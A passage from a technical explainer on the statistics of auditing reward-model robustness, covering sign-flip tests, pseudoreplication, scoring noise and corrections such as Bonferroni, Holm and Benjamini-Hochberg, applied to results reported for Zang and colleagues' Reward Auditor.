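These minimums are too low in practice, because a cell then passes only if no random arrangement matches the observed result. For example, a cell whose p-value over all possible arrangements is 0.0001, well below the threshold for 260 tests, still fails 41% of the time with 5,199 flips because of random sampling. With 99,999 flips, it passes 99% of the time. The extra flips take little compute, since they only rearrange stored differences without rerunning the reward model. Zang and colleagues do not state how many flips they used.

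The number of prompts also limits how small the p-value can be. Ten prompts allow only 1,024 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.001. With a Bonferroni correction, a cell needs at least 13 prompts to reach significance across 260 tests and at least 15 across 1,300, even if confidence falls on every prompt.

### Why a mean fall of zero is not enough

The sign-flip test is exact only if, when there is no real effect, each difference is distributed symmetrically about zero, so a fall of any size is as likely as a rise of the same size. An average difference of zero does not guarantee this symmetry.

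Suppose a perturbation lowers confidence by 0.01 on 99% of prompts and raises it by 0.99 on the remaining 1%. The average fall is zero. But a sample of 129 prompts has a 27% chance of containing none of the rare rises. All 129 differences are then falls of 0.01, and the p-value is as small as the number of flips permits. An auditor testing the average fall at the 0.05 level would get a false alarm about 27% of the time, and the p-values would be too low for any correction to remove these alarms.

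Zang and colleagues' null hypothesis is that confidences have the same distribution before and after the perturbation. This does not guarantee that the changes in confidence are symmetric around zero either. For example, a third of the prompts might have a confidence of 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8, and a perturbation might move the first group to 0.5, the second to 0.8 and the third to 0.2. The overall distribution is unchanged, yet confidence rises by 0.3 for two thirds of the prompts and falls by 0.6 for the other third. Zang and colleagues add the missing condition by separately assuming that the two values in each pair are interchangeable.

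Real differences may well be skewed, because confidence cannot exceed 1. If confidence on a prompt starts at 0.98, it can fall a long way but rise by only 0.02. A long tail of falls makes the test for falls more conservative. Many small falls combined with a few large rises, as in the first example, make it raise too many false alarms. A histogram of the differences is usually enough to reveal the problem, and adding prompts reduces it, provided no handful of prompts dominates the total.

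Zang and colleagues tested the differences in the chat subset and found that many were far from normally distributed. They give this as their reason for preferring the sign-flip test to an ordinary t-test. They also compared both tests with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The sign-flip p-values had rank correlations above 0.85 with the Wilcoxon p-values under all ten perturbations, while the t-test's correlations with them ranged from −0.02 to 0.71. Skewness alone is unlikely to explain this gap, since the sign-flip test and the t-test use the same statistic $t$ and should agree closely with 129 prompts. Comparing a two-sided t-test with one-sided versions of the other two tests would produce such a gap, but the paper does not say whether that happened.

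### One coin per prompt

The test assumes that the signs of different prompts are independent. An auditor could easily violate this assumption on RM-Bench by treating every comparison as an independent coin toss. Liu and colleagues provide each response in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), so each prompt allows nine comparisons between a better and a worse response. The 129 chat prompts therefore yield 1,161 comparisons.

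If the nine differences for a prompt have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean is $1 + 8 \times 0.5 = 5$ times as large as the test assumes. The 1,161 comparisons then carry only as much information as about 232 independent ones, and the false-alarm rate at the 0.05 level is 23%. The relative error grows as the threshold gets stricter. At the Bonferroni threshold for 260 tests, a cell with no real effect would raise a false alarm 5.6% of the time instead of 0.019%. An audit of 260 such cells would produce about 15 false alarms after correction, although the correction is supposed to limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%.

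Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. The remedy is to average the nine differences into one per prompt, or to toss one coin per prompt and reverse all nine together. The chat audit seems to have avoided the problem. The accuracy changes Zang and colleagues report for it are multiples of 1/129, which implies one comparison per prompt.

The code subset may still have a milder version of the same issue. Liu and colleagues drew its 228 prompts from HumanEvalPack, which restates 164 programming problems in six programming languages, so at least 64 of the prompts must repeat a problem. An auditor should group the prompts by problem and toss one coin per group. For mathematics, the benchmark paper reports 447 source prompts but 529 retained samples, so either one number is wrong or some prompts supplied more than one pair.

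The right unit for each coin flip depends on what the audit claims. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test language models, whose answers vary between runs. They sample many answers to a prompt and many to a perturbed version of it, and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. A permutation test checks whether the perturbation changed the answers more than they already vary for the original prompt. Sampling more answers gives more certainty about that one prompt but none about other prompts. Reward Auditor uses one difference from each of many prompts, so its conclusion applies to prompts of that kind in general. It also looks for a change in one direction, while Rauba and colleagues' method detects any shift in the answers, good or bad.

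### Scores that change between runs

A reward model should give the same text the same score every time. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who got different results from one reward model by changing only the batch size, the number of texts the software processes at once. The model agreed with the preference labels in a fixed dataset 42.9% of the time with a batch size of one, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three.

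The maintainers of RewardBench found several causes of the variation. With one type of model, five identical copies of a text in the same batch received scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. Two identical responses with those two scores would produce a preference confidence of 0.68. With another model, the software cut off the end-of-text marker from which the model reads its score. Using the wrong chat template, the layout that marks where the user's turn begins and ends, added further variation. After the maintainers corrected the template and changed two settings, the user's model scored between 45.2% and 46.1% at four batch sizes. Interconnects describes an error of 1 to 3% as unavoidable for most results of this kind.

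Noise can create false alarms when it differs between the original and perturbed texts, whereas noise that affects all texts alike only makes the differences more variable and reduces power. If an auditor scores the originals on Monday with a batch size of one and the perturbed versions on Tuesday with a batch size of eight, any effect of the new batch size will look like an effect of the perturbation. This could happen in every cell of a model at once, with extremely small p-values. Longer texts can cause the same problem even when the settings stay the same, because the software is more likely to cut them off.

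An auditor can guard against this by scoring each original and its perturbed version under identical settings. The auditor can also add a cell with no perturbation, in which the same prompts go through the whole procedure twice. If that cell is significant, the software is at fault. Scoring each text several times can also reduce the noise, but the auditor should average the repeats for each prompt before testing, because five scores of the same text count as only one prompt.

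### The margin and the direction of the test

The margin $m$ in the decision rule is meant to separate trivial falls from serious ones. Zang and colleagues define it as a fall in preference confidence but compare it with the effect size, which is measured in standard deviations. For example, a mean fall of 0.05 is an effect size of 1.0 if the standard deviation of the falls is 0.05, but 0.1 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

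A margin taken from the audit itself, such as the largest effect that did not reach significance, adds almost nothing to the rule. Since $t = \hat e\sqrt N$, an effect becomes significant in a single test at about 0.146 with 129 prompts and 0.072 with 529. The margin will lie near the threshold for the audit's sample size, so nearly every significant effect will pass it. The margin also depends on the results of the models under test, so it cannot serve as an independent standard for them.

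Even a margin chosen in advance needs a different test, because the p-value in the rule is for a null hypothesis of zero fall. If a model's true effect lies exactly at the margin, the effect will be significant in a large audit, and the observed effect size will exceed $m$ about half the time. The auditor would then declare a tolerable model unsuitable that often. To correct this, the auditor can subtract the margin, in units of confidence, from every fall before flipping the signs, provided the differences are symmetric about the margin when the true fall equals it.

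Reward Auditor tests only for falls in confidence, on the grounds that a perturbation that raises confidence poses no risk. The safety results cast doubt on this. For the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a random username lowered confidence on harmless prompts (effect size 0.87) and raised it on harmful ones (−0.89). The better response answers the user in the first subset and refuses in the second, so both results are consistent with the username moving the model towards refusals. The one-sided test detects only the fall. On harmful prompts, this model has no significant fall under any perturbation and so appears perfectly robust, even though seven of the ten perturbations raised its confidence, four of them by about one standard deviation or more.

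The opposite shift occurs too. For internlm2-20b-reward, emphasis marks raised confidence on harmless prompts (−1.00) and lowered it on harmful ones (0.54), as if they made the model favour compliance. An auditor who wants to find such shifts should test both directions and double the smaller of the two one-sided p-values. The auditor should decide to do this before seeing the results, because choosing the direction afterwards doubles the false-alarm rate.

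### Two rows of p-values to carry forward

The later methods need actual p-values, but Zang and colleagues publish only effect sizes and significance stars. A good approximation to the t-statistic is $t = \hat e\sqrt N$, where $\hat e$ is the effect size and $N$ is the number of prompts. Liu and colleagues give two values of $N$ for the chat subset, 183 in the text and 129 in the table of statistics. The accuracy changes come in steps of 1/129, so 129 is correct and $t$ is each effect size times 11.36. The one-sided p-values below come from the t-distribution with 128 degrees of freedom.

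The first model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, has several clear weaknesses. The second, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, is the one whose confidence fell slightly under all ten perturbations.

| Perturbation | Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2: effect size | t | p | Gemma-2-27B-v0.2: effect size | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis marks | −0.100 | −1.14 | 0.87 | 0.052 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.147 | 1.67 | 0.049 | 0.085 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
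| Random username | 0.170 | 1.93 | 0.028 | 0.132 | 1.50 | 0.068 |
| Random web link | 0.205 | 2.33 | 0.011 | 0.109 | 1.24 | 0.11 |
| Typing errors | 0.228 | 2.59 | 0.0054 | 0.174 | 1.98 | 0.025 |
| Lengthening | −0.044 | −0.50 | 0.69 | 0.190 | 2.16 | 0.016 |
| Headings and lists | 0.255 | 2.90 | 0.0022 | 0.077 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Synonyms | 0.435 | 4.94 | 0.000001 | 0.026 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Translation | 0.436 | 4.95 | 0.000001 | 0.182 | 2.07 | 0.020 |
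| Translation and restructuring | 0.149 | 1.69 | 0.047 | 0.192 | 2.18 | 0.016 |

Without any correction, eight of the Llama model's ten p-values and four of the Gemma model's are below 0.05. In the published table, the Llama model has six stars and the Gemma model has none. Across all 26 models, 15 cells without a star have a derived p-value below 0.05.

The most likely explanation is that the stars already include a correction, although the paper defines them by plain p-values. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg method at 5% to each model's ten derived p-values marks exactly the starred cells in 25 of the 26 rows. The exception is Qwen3-8B, which has five stars where the method would give none. Zang and colleagues propose a variant of this method for their audit. The close match also suggests that the derived p-values are near the ones they computed.

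The p-values are least certain for the Llama model's five prompt perturbations, where the differences departed most from a normal distribution. For p-values near 0.05, such as those for extra spaces and for translation with restructuring, the exact sign-flip test could give a result above or below 0.05.

Zang and colleagues repeated the chat audit on prompts from RewardBench, which gives some idea of which effects are real. The Llama model's confidence fell again under synonyms, translation, and headings and lists, with effect sizes of 0.23 to 0.35. It rose slightly under the username and the web link, where it had fallen before, and the effect of typing errors shrank from 0.23 to 0.01. For the Gemma model, eight of the ten small falls became small rises. The two benchmarks contain different kinds of chat prompts, so the original effects may be real for RM-Bench and absent elsewhere, but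 the new results make it less likely that the Gemma model has a general weakness.

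## Preventing any false alarm: Bonferroni, Holm and joint permutation

An auditor who publishes a list of named failures may want at most a 5% chance that any of them is a false alarm, which means controlling the FWER. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods need only the p-values. Joint permutation also needs the difference for every prompt, but it can find more weaknesses when the cells are correlated.

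### Bonferroni's threshold

With $m$ tests and an FWER limit of $\alpha$, Bonferroni's method declares a cell vulnerable only if its p-value is at or below $\alpha/m$. Suppose $m_0$ of the cells have no real effect. Then

$$P(\text{any false alarm}) \le \sum_{\text{cells with no effect}} P(p_j \le \alpha/m) \le m_0 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha.$$

The first step is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This holds however the events depend on one another, so the method works under any dependence between cells.

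Bonferroni is valid however the cells are related, but how conservative it is depends on that relationship. If 260 cells without real effects are independent, its threshold gives an FWER of 4.9%, just under the 5% limit. If all 260 are exact copies, the FWER is only 0.019%, and the auditor could have tested every cell at 0.05.

### Holm's steps

Holm's method, published in 1979, relaxes the threshold each time a cell passes:

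1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the second with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the third with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Declare all the cells before it vulnerable, and none after it.

Holm's method never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni's. It tests the p-values from smallest to largest, each against a threshold of at least $\alpha/m$. If a p-value is at or below $\alpha/m$, so are all the smaller ones, so the procedure cannot stop before rejecting its hypothesis.

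The FWER limit still holds. Of the $m_0$ cells with no real effect, Holm's method reaches the one with the smallest p-value first. Only cells with real effects can come before it, so at least $m_0$ cells remain at that point, and its threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. A false alarm therefore requires one of the $m_0$ cells to have a p-value at or below $\alpha/m_0$. By the union bound, this has probability at most $m_0 \cdot \alpha/m_0 = \alpha$.

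The table applies both methods to the derived p-values of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, with its ten chat cells as the test family.

| Perturbation | p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Declared vulnerable by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.000001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | Both |
| Synonyms | 0.000001 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | Both |
| Headings and lists | 0.0022 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | Both |
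| Typing errors | 0.0054 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | Holm only |
| Random web link | 0.011 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | Neither |

Holm's method stops at the web link, so the remaining five cells aren't significant either. Of the eight p-values below 0.05, four remain significant under Holm and three under Bonferroni.

The extra weakness, to typing errors, is the least certain of the four. Its p-value is close to Bonferroni's threshold and could fall on either side under the exact sign-flip test. It was also the only one that did not recur on RewardBench prompts. Neither fact counts against Holm's method, which has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and needs no further assumptions. Bonferroni's single threshold is easier to explain, but there is no statistical reason to prefer it.

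Four p-values for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 are below 0.05, but none remains significant under either method because the smallest, 0.016, is more than three times the first threshold.

### All 260 chat cells as one family

With the whole chat grid as one family, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.00019, and a cell with 129 prompts needs a t-statistic of about 3.65, which corresponds to an effect size of 3.65/√129, or 0.32. The required effect grows slowly with the size of the family:

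| Tests in the family | Bonferroni threshold | Smallest significant effect size with 129 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| 260 | 0.00019 | 0.32 |
| 1,300 | 0.000038 | 0.36 |

These are the effects an auditor has to observe, so a cell whose true effect is exactly 0.32 would pass the threshold for 260 tests only about half the time.

Of the 260 effect sizes that Zang and colleagues report for the chat subset, 120 correspond to a p-value below 0.05, and 52 pass the Bonferroni threshold. Translation accounts for 17 of the 52, synonyms for 11 and the random web link for seven. None involve emphasis marks or extra spaces. Nineteen of the 26 models still have at least one significant weakness. For the Llama model, only translation and synonyms remain significant, because correcting for the larger family of tests rules out headings and lists as well as typing errors.

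Holm's method adds no rejections here. After 52 rejections, it requires an effect size of at least 0.3155, and the largest remaining one is 0.315. Rounding in the published table could reverse that result, but at most one cell would change.

The correction also drops 68 cells that are significant without it. Most of these are probably real weaknesses, because we would expect only 13 false alarms even if no cell had a real effect.

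### Flipping all the cells together

Bonferroni's method has to allow for the worst possible dependence between cells. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's maximum-statistic method, from 1993, estimates the actual dependence from the data. Brain-imaging researchers use it widely. In this audit it would work as follows:

1. Arrange the falls in confidence in a table with one row for each of the 129 prompts and one column for each of the 260 cells. Compute the t-statistic of every column.
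2. Toss one coin per prompt. If it shows tails, reverse the signs of the whole row, across all models and perturbations.
3. Recompute the 260 t-statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 9,999 times.
5. Take the 500th largest of the recorded maxima as the threshold, and declare every cell with a larger observed t-statistic vulnerable.

Each cell also gets an adjusted p-value, $(c+1)/(B+1)$, where $c$ now counts the repetitions whose maximum was at least as large as the cell's own t-statistic. The auditor compares this p-value directly with 0.05.

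The recorded maxima show how large the most extreme of 260 results tends to be by chance. A false alarm occurs only if a cell without a real effect exceeds the threshold. Including cells with real effects in the maxima can only raise the threshold, so the FWER stays at or below 5%.

Reversing the signs of whole rows preserves the correlations between cells. In the earlier sign-flip example, six falls gave a p-value of 3/64, or 0.047. If a second cell has the same six falls, the two t-statistics are equal under every flip, so the adjusted p-value stays at 0.047, whereas Bonferroni's method would double it to 0.094. If the second cell instead has rises of the same size wherever the first has falls, one of the two t-statistics is extreme in six of the 64 arrangements, so the adjusted p-value is 6/64, the same as Bonferroni's.

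The gain for 260 cells depends on how strongly their test statistics are correlated. If every pair has the same correlation, the approximate requirements are:

| Correlation between any two cells | Smallest significant effect size with 129 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.15 |

At a correlation of 0.5, 60 of the chat cells would pass instead of 52. The true correlations are unknown because the published tables omit the per-prompt differences needed to calculate them. They are probably positive, because the cells share prompts and half of the 26 models have Llama 3 or 3.1 in their names. Zang and colleagues also found that translation and translation with restructuring had closely related effects in every prompt family.

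The maximum-statistic method still works with 999 flips, which are too few for Bonferroni's method with 260 tests. Its threshold is the cutoff for the top 5% of the maxima, rather than the top 0.019% of each cell's results. More flips still make the threshold more stable.

### What joint flipping assumes

For the cells without a real effect, flipping the signs of all of a prompt's differences together must leave their joint distribution unchanged. This is stronger than requiring symmetry in each cell separately. Skewed differences can violate this requirement, and a few badly skewed cells can produce false alarms in the whole family.

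The auditor must also use the same coin toss for every cell that shares a prompt. Separate tosses would destroy the correlations between cells and give a threshold close to Bonferroni's. To cover all five prompt families, the auditor tosses a coin once for each prompt in each family and takes the maximum over all 1,300 cells.

The t-statistic is a better choice here than the average fall. Cells with highly variable differences produce large average falls by chance, so most of the maxima would come from them, and the resulting threshold would be so high that cells with less variable differences could hardly reach it.

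### Removing the cells already found

In 2005, Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed a stepwise version of the maximum-statistic method that improves on the original much as Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's. The auditor runs the first round as above and sets aside the cells that pass. The next round takes the maximum over only the remaining cells, which gives a lower or equal threshold. The auditor repeats this until no new cell passes. Every round can use the same stored flips.

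The stepwise version never finds fewer weaknesses, but it helps noticeably only if the early rounds remove a large part of the family. Removing 52 of 260 cells would lower Bonferroni's required effect size of 0.32 by less than 0.01, and removing 160 would lower it to 0.30. Removing cells that have little correlation with the rest can also help, since such cells raise the maxima most.

Westfall and Young's original argument relied on subset pivotality, which requires that the joint behaviour of the cells without real effects not depend on which other cells have real effects. Romano and Wolf showed that stepwise control is possible under weaker conditions, and their method also works with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed prompts with replacement. The bootstrap is useful for comparing models with one another because it can remove the average differences between them while keeping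 each model's own variability. Randomly swapping results among all the models would treat them all as equal, even when an auditor only wants to know whether two of them are.

### Naming the most robust model

Calling a model the most robust means claiming that it is more robust than every other model in the audit. If the auditor chose the model before the audit, it must beat each of its 25 rivals at the 0.05 level, and by the intersection-union argument no further correction is needed. Usually, though, the auditor picks the model with the best result, and that model may have come first because the sample of prompts happened to favor it.

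In the chat results, Starling-RM-34B has the lowest average effect size over the ten perturbations, −0.0245, barely below tulu-2-dpo-13b at −0.0233. Each effect size has a standard error of about 0.09. Even if a model's ten results were independent, their average would have a standard error of about 0.03, more than twenty times the gap between the two models.

A method called multiple comparisons with the best accounts for the selection. The auditor will wrongly rule out the most robust model only if at least one of the 25 others appears significantly better. By the union bound, testing each of these comparisons at 0.05/25, or 0.002, limits that risk to 5%. Because the auditor does not know which model is the most robust, they compare every model with the 25 others and keep it on the list unless at least one appears significantly better. The final list contains the most robust model with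 at least 95% probability. If only one model remains, the auditor can name it as the winner.

Each comparison should be paired. For every prompt, the auditor averages a model's falls over the ten perturbations and subtracts its rival's average. A bootstrap of the largest difference can replace the threshold of 0.002, and usually has more power because all 25 comparisons share the candidate's random error.

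*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) applies a paired-bootstrap version of this method to data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. When models were ranked on new samples of prompts, the reported winner was the truly best model only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The bootstrap lists contained the best model at least 95% of the time, but each list had 8 to 35 models. The reported winners could still have been good choices, because when ten models are almost equal, the winner is usually not the best one but is almost as good.

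The winner's score is also likely to be too high, because selection favours models that were lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. The top two of 173 models scored 79.2%, and correcting for the inflation reduced this to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The same bias would make the most robust reward model in an audit look more robust than it is.

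### Ranks with error bars

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini give each model a range of plausible ranks. They test every pair of models in both directions and apply Holm's correction. If three models are significantly better than a given model, its rank can be no better than fourth. If five of 15 models are significantly worse, its rank can be no worse than tenth.

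One study compared 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Treating each combination of subject, question and wording as a separate observation gave 570,000 observations per model and separated the models clearly. Averaging the results within each subject and using the 57 subjects as observations made the ranges overlap, and three models could have ranked fourth. Using wordings as observations gave a clear ranking even with only 57 wordings, so the uncertainty came mainly from differences between subjects.

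In a reward-model audit, a clear winner on the tested prompts may therefore not win on other kinds of prompts. An audit with five prompt families has only five observations for that broader claim. A sign-flip test on five observations cannot give a p-value below 1/32, so its result could not remain significant after correction for even two tests.

The guarantee on the ranges also depends on how the auditor corrects. A separate Holm correction for each model gives ranges that are each correct with 95% probability. But an auditor who looks through all the ranges and picks the best one needs them all to be correct together, which requires a correction over every pair. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the separate guarantee is not enough for a selection made after ranking.

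The same paper tests a common shortcut: resampling the data, ranking the models each time and reporting the middle 95% or so of the ranks. In simulations with tied models, these ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the Holm ranges. The shortcut fails because chance gaps between tied models in the original data carry over into the resamples, where they are counted as real differences. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing fewer tasks in each resample than the benchmark contains, so that random variation outweighs small chance gaps.

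Sometimes the winner is still clear after correction. Neuhof and Benjamini also analysed human votes between 45 language models from the Arena platform. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place, while the second-placed model could have been anywhere from second to seventh. The leader's score was 44 points ahead, and each model's score had a standard error of about three points. A gap that large would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction over all the pairs.

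Models that a test cannot separate are not necessarily equal. Xu and colleagues place 13 of the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified in a leading tier because their ranges share at least one rank, but they stress that the tier represents an unresolved ranking. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for generating the next part of a story in text, images and sound, avoids such tiers. It compares 32 system configurations on 900 story transitions and applies Holm's method to all 496 pairs. The top two differ by 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.05, so the winner is uncertain. However, the benchmark's designers had also singled out 12 configurations built on large language models before looking at the ranks. After correction, these 12 beat the other 20 in all 240 comparisons.

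## Limiting the share of false alarms: Benjamini-Hochberg and its variants

An auditor who compiles a list of weaknesses to repair can usually accept a few wrong entries if most of the list is right. The method Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 suits this purpose because it limits the FDR instead of the FWER. It usually finds more weaknesses than Holm's method because its threshold rises with the number of findings.

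### The steps, applied to two reward models

With $m$ tests and an FDR limit of $\alpha$, the Benjamini-Hochberg method has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $i\alpha/m$.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold. Declare that cell vulnerable, along with every cell that has a smaller p-value.

Benjamini-Hochberg finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and declares vulnerable every cell up to that one, whereas Holm's method stops at the first p-value that misses. With p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05. The second p-value meets its threshold, so the auditor declares both cells vulnerable, even though 0.03 is above 0.025.

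The table shows the method applied at 5% to the derived p-values of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, with each model's ten chat cells as one test family.

| Rank | Threshold | Llama model | p | Gemma model | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | Translation | 0.000001 | Translation and restructuring | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.010 | Synonyms | 0.000001 | Lengthening | 0.016 |
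| 3 | 0.015 | Headings and lists | 0.0022 | Translation | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.020 | Typing errors | 0.0054 | Typing errors | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.025 | Random web link | 0.011 | Random username | 0.068 |
| 6 | 0.030 | Random username | 0.028 | Random web link | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.035 | Translation and restructuring | 0.047 | Spaces around punctuation | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.040 | Spaces around punctuation | 0.049 | Headings and lists | 0.19 |
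| 9 | 0.045 | Lengthening | 0.69 | Emphasis marks | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.050 | Emphasis marks | 0.87 | Synonyms | 0.38 |

Benjamini-Hochberg declares six weaknesses in the Llama model, compared with four under Holm's method and three under Bonferroni's. It declares none in the Gemma model, but the result is close. If the FDR limit were 7% instead of 5%, the fourth threshold would be 0.028, and the method would declare four cells at once.

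Benjamini-Hochberg removes a small share of findings when real effects are common and a large share when they are rare. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) tested whether 12 features of a prompt edit are associated with gains or losses in five groups of tasks. Of the 60 tests, 11 were significant without correction and two after Benjamini-Hochberg. In the chat results of Reward Auditor, 120 of the 260 cells have a derived p-value below 0.05, and 101 of them remain significant after Benjamini-Hochberg is applied to the whole grid as one family.

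### Why the method works for independent cells

Suppose the p-values are independent, and $m_0$ of the $m$ cells have no real effect. Let $R$ be the number of cells the method declares. For a cell with no real effect and p-value $p_i$, let $R_i$ be the number the method would declare if $p_i$ were replaced with zero.

Lowering a p-value never reduces the number of declared cells, so $R_i \ge R$. If $p_i \le \alpha R_i/m$, the replacement doesn't change that number, because cell $i$ already counted towards $R_i$. The method therefore declares cell $i$ exactly when $p_i \le \alpha R_i/m$, and in that case $R = R_i$.

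If the method declares cell $i$, the cell contributes $1/R$ to the false discovery proportion. Its expected contribution is

$$E\left[\frac{1\{p_i \le \alpha R_i/m\}}{R_i}\right] \le E\left[\frac{\alpha R_i/m}{R_i}\right] = \frac{\alpha}{m}.$$

The inequality holds because $R_i$ depends only on the other p-values. Once those are fixed, $p_i$ is still an ordinary p-value with at most a probability $x$ of falling at or below $x$. Adding up the $m_0$ cells without a real effect gives

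$$\text{FDR} \le \frac{m_0}{m}\,\alpha.$$

The method is thus stricter than necessary whenever some effects are real. If 160 of 260 cells have a real weakness, a nominal limit of 5% gives an actual FDR of at most 1.9%. The auditor cannot simply raise the limit to compensate, because the share of true null hypotheses is usually unknown (*Multiple testing*, 2026).

### What a 5% FDR promises about one audit

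The guarantee limits the average share of false alarms over repeated audits. If every audit reported six weaknesses, one false alarm would make up 17% of a list, so a 5% FDR would allow one false alarm in 30% of the audits and none in the rest. It would also allow six false alarms in one audit out of 20 and none in the rest.

If a model has no real weaknesses, every finding is a false alarm, so the false discovery proportion is one whenever there is at least one finding. The FDR then equals the FWER, as *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) points out. The method therefore protects a fully robust model as well as Bonferroni's does, and becomes more lenient only when there are real weaknesses to find.

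A 5% FDR applies to the list as a whole, so it does not mean that each entry has a 5% chance of being wrong. The entries with the largest p-values are the most doubtful. The guarantee also does not carry over to a part of the list that the auditor picks afterwards. If a developer reads only the entries about usernames and web links, the share of false alarms among those can be well above 5%.

### Cells that share prompts and a baseline

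The proof requires independent p-values, which an audit does not have. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that the same limit holds under a condition called positive regression dependence. Under this condition, a higher p-value in a cell without a real effect never makes high p-values in the other cells less likely. Formally, for each such cell $i$ and every set $D$ of p-value lists that still contains a list after any of its values increases, $P(p \in D \mid p_i = x)$ must not decrease as $x$ grows. One-sided tests based on jointly normal statistics meet this condition if none of their correlations is negative.

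An audit tends to produce such correlations because all ten falls for a prompt start from the same unperturbed confidence. Suppose each confidence is a typical value for the prompt plus a deviation due to the exact wording, and that these deviations are independent with variance $v$. Each fall is then the unperturbed deviation minus a perturbed one, so it has variance $2v$. Two falls share the unperturbed deviation, so their covariance is $v$ and their correlation is 0.5. If a model is unusually confident about the original wordings, its confidence will tend to fall under all ten perturbations.

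This argument makes positive dependence plausible but does not guarantee it. If two perturbations push a model in opposite directions on the same prompts, their effects can outweigh the shared baseline. Different models share no baseline, so the argument is weaker for the full grid. Zang and colleagues found positive correlations between all ten perturbations in the chat subset, but they compared effect sizes across the 26 models, so the correlations partly reflect real similarities between the models' weaknesses. An auditor should instead correlate the falls across prompts within each model, and then across models.

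Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests. It divides every threshold by the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 2.93 for ten tests and 6.14 for 260. The worst case it guards against inflates the FDR by a factor of order $\log m$, according to *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025).

For the Llama model, the first five corrected thresholds are 0.0017, 0.0034, 0.0051, 0.0068 and 0.0085. The fourth p-value, 0.0054, passes, but the fifth, 0.011, and all later ones fail. This leaves the same four weaknesses that Holm's method finds. Since Holm's method also works under any dependence and limits the FWER as well, the auditor gains nothing from the Benjamini-Yekutieli version here. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version does better in large families with many effects. In the full chat grid, it keeps about 75 cells,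 compared with 52 for Holm's method.

### How much damage dependence can do

Several results from 2026 narrow the gap between the 5% limit that holds under positive dependence and the much worse limit for arbitrary dependence. They assume the test statistics are jointly normal, which is a reasonable approximation for averages over 129 prompts.

*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) deals with two-sided tests, which an auditor would use to look for rises as well as falls in confidence. It shows that correlation can push their FDR above the nominal level. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, went further and showed that no fixed multiple of the nominal level $q$ limits the FDR in all cases. For one-sided tests, Lei's lower bound on the worst-case FDR is

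$$\frac{q\sqrt{\log(1/q)}}{\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{q}{2} + o(q),$$

where the last term becomes negligible as $q$ shrinks. Without that term, the formula gives about 7.4% for a nominal 5%. The corresponding figure for two-sided tests is about 5.7%.

The inflation is also bounded. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved that the FDR at nominal level $q$ is at most of order $q\log(1/q)$ for any number of tests, any correlations and any real effects. An auditor can therefore make the FDR as small as desired by lowering $q$. Wei also showed that if no cell has a real effect, the chance of any false alarm in two-sided tests is at most $e$ times the nominal level, or 13.6% for a nominal 5%.

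Small families of tests seem to be fairly safe. *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case with eight one-sided tests in which the FDR is 21/20 of the nominal level, so a nominal 5% becomes 5.25%. Within the restricted class of correlation patterns the paper studies, the FDR exceeds the nominal level only with eight or more tests, and it never exceeds 1.134 times that level. Lei's larger figure shows that other patterns can be worse.

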